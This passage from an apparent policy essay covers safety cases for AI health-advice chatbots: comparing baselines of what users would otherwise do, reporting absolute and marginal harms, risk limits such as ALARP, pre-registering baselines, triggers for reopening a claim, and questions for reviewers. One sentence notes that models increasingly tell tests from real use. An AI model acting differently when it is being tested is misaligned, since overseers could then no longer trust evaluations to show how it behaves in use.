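The table uses a rate of 12 per 1,000 for the chatbot, on the assumption that the rate is the same for all users. Even in the developer's original comparison with web search, the difference between the rates is positive or negative depending on whether the search engine gives AI answers.

The difference between the two main mixes comes mostly from people who would have gone straight to care. Let x be their share, and keep the other three groups in the proportions of the first mix. The chatbot neither adds nor prevents harm when

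2x + 14.2(1 − x) = 12,

which gives x = 2.2/12.2, or about 18%. (With the proportions of the second mix, the answer is the one in six calculated earlier.) The claim allows 1 extra harmful outcome per 1,000, so it fails only when the baseline drops below 11, at an x of 3.2/12.2, or about 26%.

Suppose the developer can establish only that x is between 10% and 25%. The chatbot could then cause anything from 98 fewer harmful outcomes a month to 85 more. The claim still holds, since it allows up to 100 more, but the developer can't say the chatbot makes people safer.

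Developers can also use the calculation to improve the product. Under the second mix, 30,000 consultations a month come from people who were about to get care, and the chatbot raises the number of harmful outcomes among them from 60 to 360. It could first ask whether the person was already planning to get care and, if so, tell them to go. If 16,000 of the 30,000 then went as planned and had harmful outcomes at that group's usual rate, the extra 160 harmful outcomes would disappear.

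### Reporting marginal and absolute figures together

If the developer reports only that the chatbot prevents 220 harmful outcomes a month, nobody learns that 1,200 remain. If a regulator sees only the 1,200, it might ban the chatbot, and under the first mix 1,420 people a month would then be harmed. Publishing both numbers also lets outsiders add them to get the baseline of 1,420 and check whether it is plausible.

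Chen, Ma and colleagues' MARIA framework instead estimates only the difference between two systems when nobody can measure the absolute risk of either. For health advice, though, the developer can follow up a sample of users and count the harms.

Whether 1,200 is tolerable depends on risk acceptance criteria, which specify how much risk is acceptable and why. Ziosi and colleagues give an example from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks in between to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

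Under ALARP, the developer should still show users the nurse line's number, even with 220 fewer harmful outcomes overall. Some users would have been safer calling the line, and showing the number would take very little effort.

AI companies' frameworks offer little help in setting a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. xAI, for example, referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but did not say how likely such an event would have to be before the company would act. Almost all the companies also scored zero on seeking outside guidance about how much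 risk to tolerate.

These scores reflect only written commitments about catastrophes, not what companies do or how they handle everyday advice. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, also helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. Still, a health developer looking for an established numerical limit would not find one in these frameworks.

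Developers also have a conflict of interest when they set their own limit. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe an alternative in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain events. A comparable guarantee for the chatbot might be that it never advises waiting when someone reports signs of a stroke. Nobody can yet guarantee this from the inner workings of a language model, but the developer could add a separate filter that recognizes common descriptions of a stroke and shows the emergency number.

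### Fixing the baseline before the results

The sensitivity table has nine baselines, with results ranging from 800 fewer harmful outcomes to 1,000 more. A developer who chose a baseline after seeing the results could nearly always find a favorable one without reporting a false number. McCaslin and colleagues cite a similar case, in which companies compared their models with outdated scores for competitors' models to make their own look better.

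The developer has to measure the mix of alternatives, but it can fix its method in advance, including the wording of the question, the sample and the date. It should file this plan with someone outside the company, along with the limit and the results that would make it withdraw the claim. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to report whether they registered such conditions beforehand.

If a planned baseline turns out to be wrong, as it did when the first survey left out people who would have gone straight to care, the developer should correct it, report the results under both baselines and explain the change. Stelling and colleagues criticize some companies for revising their frameworks without clear justification. Google DeepMind, for instance, replaced a list of the evidence it would monitor after release with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". Anthropic, by contrast, published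 a long explanation when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so readers can judge whether they agree with its reasons.

### When to reopen the claim

*CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for tracking AI risk over time, points out that a model's risk can change with the data, the algorithm or the conditions of use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm will follow, and recommends explicit triggers for retesting. Such triggers seem to be rare. Of the 112 studies reviewed for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, at most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring and governance during operation.

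**New kinds of users.** The developer should repeat its survey whenever it enters a new country, signs a large partner or sees a marked change in users' ages or symptoms. For example, if a hospital starts recommending the chatbot to patients it has just discharged, they will be sicker than the people in the trial, and more of them would have gone straight back to hospital without the chatbot. The developer should also recheck its claim when use grows past a set level, because at 300,000 consultations a month the same limit of 1 per 1,000 would allow 300 extra harmful outcomes a month.

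The alternatives to AI advice can change or disappear. A nurse line might shorten its hours, or a search engine might add AI answers. The developer will not see these changes in its own data, so someone has to check the alternatives every few months. If AI caused an alternative to decline, that decline should not lower the standard for AI advice.

A developer that builds its chatbot on another company's model may not control updates to that model or even hear about them. The developer can run a fixed set of written cases every day and investigate if the answers change. But identical answers do not prove that the model is unchanged, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

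Most of these triggers affect only part of the safety case. New users require new estimates of the shares and harm rates, while a model update doesn't affect the evidence about the nurse line. Developers can therefore reopen a claim without repeating all the work, which should make them more willing to do it.

The triggers should take effect before the limit is reached. The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin for uncertainties such as improvements in a model after testing, but Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave one out. The health developer might promise no more than 1 extra harmful outcome per 1,000 but start an investigation at 0.5 per 1,000. Developers should also track changes in risk outside their own models. Of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, 10 scored 10% or less on this.

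### What one claim cannot cover

The rewritten claim concerns adults in Britain with new symptoms. A general-purpose assistant also gives advice on mixing medicines, fighting an eviction and investing a pension. Without it, people might ask a pharmacist, a free legal clinic or a relative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. The claim about symptoms therefore provides hardly any support for a claim about evictions.

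Adding up results across domains does not solve the problem. Suppose the assistant prevents 220 cases of serious harm a month among people with symptoms, but causes 150 tenants to lose their homes because they miss a court deadline. The difference of 70 has no clear meaning unless someone decides how many evictions are as bad as a heart attack. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for combining risks, such as weighted sums, but consider how to do this for advanced AI largely unresolved. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable.

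Safety standards differ on such trade-offs. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle that allows a risk to increase if risk falls at least as much elsewhere. The French guide to tram safety does not allow offsets between, for example, pedestrian accidents and derailments. The stricter approach suits advice better, because a tenant who loses a home does not benefit when someone else gets prompt treatment.

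A developer could write separate claims for the domains where harm is likely to be greatest, then publish the share of conversations those claims cover. If that share were 60%, readers would know the developer had made no claim about the other 40%. Sorting conversations by domain will be imperfect, because someone asking about an eviction may mention a tight chest in passing.

Some harmful uses will be missing from every list. Safety cases can't rule out unknown risks, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these cases may create a false sense of safety when risks are numerous or poorly defined. Touzet and colleagues therefore want developers to model the routes from hazard to harm first and use the results in the safety case. Reading a random sample of conversations from outside the covered domains would be an easy way to find routes the developer has missed.

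### Questions for a reviewer

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* advises reviewers to decide which parts of a case are weakest before they read the developer's own assessment. Reviewers also need checking. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test from work on cyber risk in which an expert was asked to assess 12 probabilities, three of which had been deliberately falsified along with the reasons given for them. A regulator could likewise plant a few errors to see whether its reviewers catch them.

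A reviewer of a claim about AI advice could ask:

1. What would these users have done without the AI, and could they answer that they would have gone straight to care?
2. Does the baseline include other AI systems, and what is its date?
3. When did the developer choose the baseline and the limit, and who outside the company has a record of them?
4. Is the whole confidence interval for added harm below the limit?
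5. How many people come to harm in total, and who decided that this was acceptable?
6. Which users are worse off with the AI, even if the average improves?
7. How large a change in the mix of alternatives would reverse the conclusion?
8. Are people now using the version that the developer tested?
9. Which events would reopen the claim, and who is watching for them?
10. Which part of the argument does the developer trust least?
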